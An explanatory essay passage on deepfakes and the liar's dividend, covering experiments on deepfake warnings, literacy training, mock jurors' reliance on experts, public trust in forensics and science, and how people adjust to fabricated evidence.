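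Neither team found that a single false claim lowered trust in the media compared with silence. Schiff and colleagues found lower trust after a false claim than after an apology, perhaps because a politician who apologises confirms that the reporting was right. The German experiment did not find this effect.

Outside the laboratory, people may not believe someone who says a recording is fake. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines the replies to Mubarak Ardol, a Sudanese politician who said in 2023 that opponents had used AI to fake his voice. Many people distrusted his claim, and some told him he wasn't important enough for anyone to fake.

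A false claim that evidence is fabricated can help the person making it even if nobody believes it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), which discusses the International Criminal Court, points out that such a claim can delay a trial and force both sides into expensive disputes between experts. Defence lawyers already had a similar tactic in the "Trojan horse" defence, in which the accused says that malware put the illegal files on his computer. Draft Rule 901(c) would stop bare claims of fabrication by requiring some evidence for them.

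### Warnings that make people doubt real video

Teaching the public about deepfakes can make people doubt genuine recordings. In one of two 2020 experiments reported in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022), 1,396 people watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer before conventional medicine. Half saw the real video and half saw a deepfake version. Half of each group also saw a warning above the video that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said. On a seven-point scale, the warning raised belief that the video was fake by 0.5 points for the deepfake and 0.73 for the real one, so it made people more suspicious without making them more accurate.

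In the other experiment, 1,925 people watched a genuine 2002 clip in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. The warning raised the share who thought the clip was a deepfake from 24 to 35 per cent. It also cut by 14 percentage points the share who later said, correctly, that he had ever supported access to abortion. The warning appeared directly above the clip, and a news report seen a week earlier may have a weaker effect.

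Suspicion that real footage is fake has hurt people. In 2021 police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of making a deepfake of high-school cheerleaders vaping. The officer said he had relied on his "naked eye", and forensic experts found no evidence of manipulation. A University College Cork study of misinformation about deepfakes in the Ukraine war found that much of it came from people labelling real footage as fake, according to The Irish Times (*University College Cork study finds ‘deepfakes’ from Ukraine war undermining trust*, 2023).

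Newer studies suggest that specific lessons avoid the problem better than general warnings. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or one of five short lessons, including written tips, example pictures and a game. The best improved people's ability to spot deepfake images by up to 13 percentage points without reducing trust in real ones. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that brief training by experts made intelligence analysts more accurate on real images. But, like Gray's five-minute lesson on generated faces, this training may stop working as generators improve.

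Teaching through feedback has been less successful. *Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence*, by Jenkins, Lamers James and Hausknecht, describes an experiment at Swansea University in which telling people how well they had done made them more suspicious of later videos but no more accurate.

People are also unreliable when they describe how suspicious they are. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), 70 per cent of one group and 89 per cent of another said they tended to assume an image was AI-generated when they couldn't decide. Yet both groups correctly classified about 80 per cent of the real images and only 58 and 40 per cent of the generated ones, so in practice they leaned towards "real".

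### Mock jurors and expert evidence

Jurors, unlike people scrolling through social media, can hear from an examiner and discuss the evidence. In September 2023 the Swansea team showed mock jurors a recorded fictional trial that included a real video of an airstrike in Yemen, and transcribed their deliberations. According to Jenkins and colleagues, the jurors generally accepted that the video was genuine because they trusted the expert witness, and deepfakes were not central to their discussion. They still hesitated to rely on the video because the person who filmed it was not there to testify.

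This was one exercise with one video, and the jurors might have reacted differently if a lawyer had pressed a deepfake claim. Their caution was still sensible, because even if an expert confirms that nobody altered a file, only a witness who was there can say what happened before filming started.

Jurors also respond to information about experts' mistakes, though not consistently. In 2020 Brandon Garrett, William Crozier and Rebecca Grady gave 897 mock jurors written testimony about a fingerprint or voice comparison. Jurors who learned the error rate for fingerprints were less likely to convict, but the error rate for voice comparison made no clear difference, perhaps because jurors already doubted it. In 2021 Gregory Mitchell and Garrett found, with about 1,700 adults, that a defence expert could cancel out the effect of a prosecution expert's fingerprint match. This would protect a defendant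 from a false match, but it could also lead jurors to disregard a correct one. An earlier experiment by Levett and Kovera suggests the same danger, because an opposing expert made jurors more sceptical but no better at telling good evidence from bad.

Exposing a fake may not undo its effect. *Deepfakes in Court* (2025) warns that evidence can keep influencing people who know that AI made it. In a 2021 study of more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands, described by PsyPost, people doubted fake videos of politicians but still thought less of the politicians afterwards, mostly for a short time. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) found in an experiment with 2,085 people that journalists' fact checks reduced the damage that fake scandal videos did to a politician's reputation. A judge who tells jurors to ignore a fake recording should therefore explain how the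 checker exposed it.

### After experts fail in public

Nobody seems to have surveyed the same public before and after the Mayfield error, the FBI's hair review or the Horizon convictions, so there is no direct measure of how those failures affected trust. Surveys taken after some of them suggest that many people never heard the news or never absorbed it. In a 2017 study, Koehler asked American adults how often forensic examiners wrongly declare a match. The typical answer was one in 5.5 million for fingerprints and one in a million for bite marks, though tests on pig skin had put the bite-mark figure at about one in six.

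An Australian study published in 2019 by Gianni Ribeiro and colleagues found less confidence in forensic work than Koehler's survey had. Participants thought the work error-prone and dependent on human judgment, and their estimates of its accuracy ranged from 65 per cent for document analysis to 90 per cent for DNA. The wording may explain much of the difference between the surveys, since few people have a clear idea of what "one in a million" means. But even 90 per cent is too low for a simple DNA sample. By O'Neill's standard, people trusted bite marks far too much in Koehler's survey and DNA too little in Ribeiro's.

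Researchers know more about trust in scientists. In experiments published in 2020, Tobias Wingen and colleagues found that people who learned that many psychology findings fail to replicate trusted psychology less. Telling them about greater transparency, explaining the failures or reporting that replication had improved did not significantly restore trust, though the samples could have missed small effects. Niels Mede and colleagues reported in 2021 that most respondents to a representative German survey hadn't heard of the "replication crisis". Most saw attempts to repeat studies as a sign that science checks itself, but supporters of the far-right party AfD tended to say that failed replications showed science couldn't be trusted.

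Overall confidence can also change for reasons unrelated to expert error. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 87 per cent in April 2020 to 73 per cent in 2023, then rose to 76 per cent in 2024. Between 2020 and 2024 the share fell by 19 points among Republicans and 3 among Democrats, which suggests that pandemic politics mattered more than any laboratory's mistakes. Gallup found that confidence in American courts fell from 59 to 35 per cent over the same years, during disputes over abortion and the prosecution of Donald Trump. In 2025 Viktoria Cologna and colleagues reported that trust in scientists averaged 3.6 out of 5 among 71,922 people surveyed in 68 countries.

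The National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts* expresses a reasonable fear, but no before-and-after survey has yet tested it.

### Loyalty or adjustment

On one account, people who can't check evidence fall back on loyalty and believe whoever is on their side. In 2011 Dan Kahan and colleagues presented 1,500 Americans with fictional scientists who had excellent credentials. Participants were much more likely to call a scientist an expert when his view on climate change, nuclear waste or carrying guns suited their own outlook. The partisan split in Pew's figures and the reaction of AfD supporters also fit this account. Schiff and colleagues' results support it only in part. Blaming opponents raised support for a politician by 0.28 standard deviations among members of the politician's own party, but also by 0.17 among members of the other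 party, although loyalty should have made them harder to win over.

The rival account is that people adjust, as they did to doctored photographs, by asking who supplied an item and what else supports it. Photographers were faking pictures by the 1860s, when somebody put Abraham Lincoln's head on the body of another politician, John Calhoun. Jenkins and colleagues date the first reported trial over photographic manipulation to 1869, when William Mumler was tried for fraud in New York for selling portraits in which customers appeared with the ghosts of their relatives. Photographers explained several ways to produce such pictures, but the judge let him go because the prosecution had not proved that he used any of them. American courts later accepted photographs mainly when a witness swore that they were accurate. The Swansea jurors reasoned similarly when they wanted to hear from whoever had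 filmed the airstrike.

The comparison with photography is encouraging but incomplete. Faking a photograph used to take skill and time, whereas AI-made false content is now nearly a quarter of what the British fact-checking charity Full Fact checks, according to its *What's the harm?* (2026). That share doesn't measure how much of what people see online is fake, but it does give their suspicion some basis. In *Who Bears the Costs of Fake AI Images and Misinformation Online?*, Russell (2026) reports research on the limits and drawbacks of expecting everyone to be constantly sceptical.

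Adjustment can also leave honest people worse off. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as the probability a reasonable viewer would give to a genuine unsigned recording being fake after it has passed a detector. In the earlier detector example, where 30 per cent of files are fake, 30 fakes and 665 genuine files pass out of every 1,000, so the probability is about 4 per cent.

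If 90 per cent of the genuine recordings carry a signature that forgers can't copy, only about 67 unsigned genuine recordings pass, and the chance rises to

30 ÷ (30 + 67) ≈ 31 per cent.

It would then be quite reasonable to doubt unsigned recordings, and someone caught on an unsigned video could much more plausibly claim it was fake. Honest people with old phones would face the same doubt. Starling Lab (2026) quotes a warning that people without expensive cameras that sign their pictures may be less likely to be believed when their evidence is authentic.

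The two accounts overlap because relying on a source usually means relying on its reputation. An examiner's reputation is a good guide if it comes from blind tests, but a poor one if it comes from taking the side people favor. A voter who can't examine a video may still learn whether a newspaper corrects its mistakes, but only if someone else finds those mistakes and reports them.
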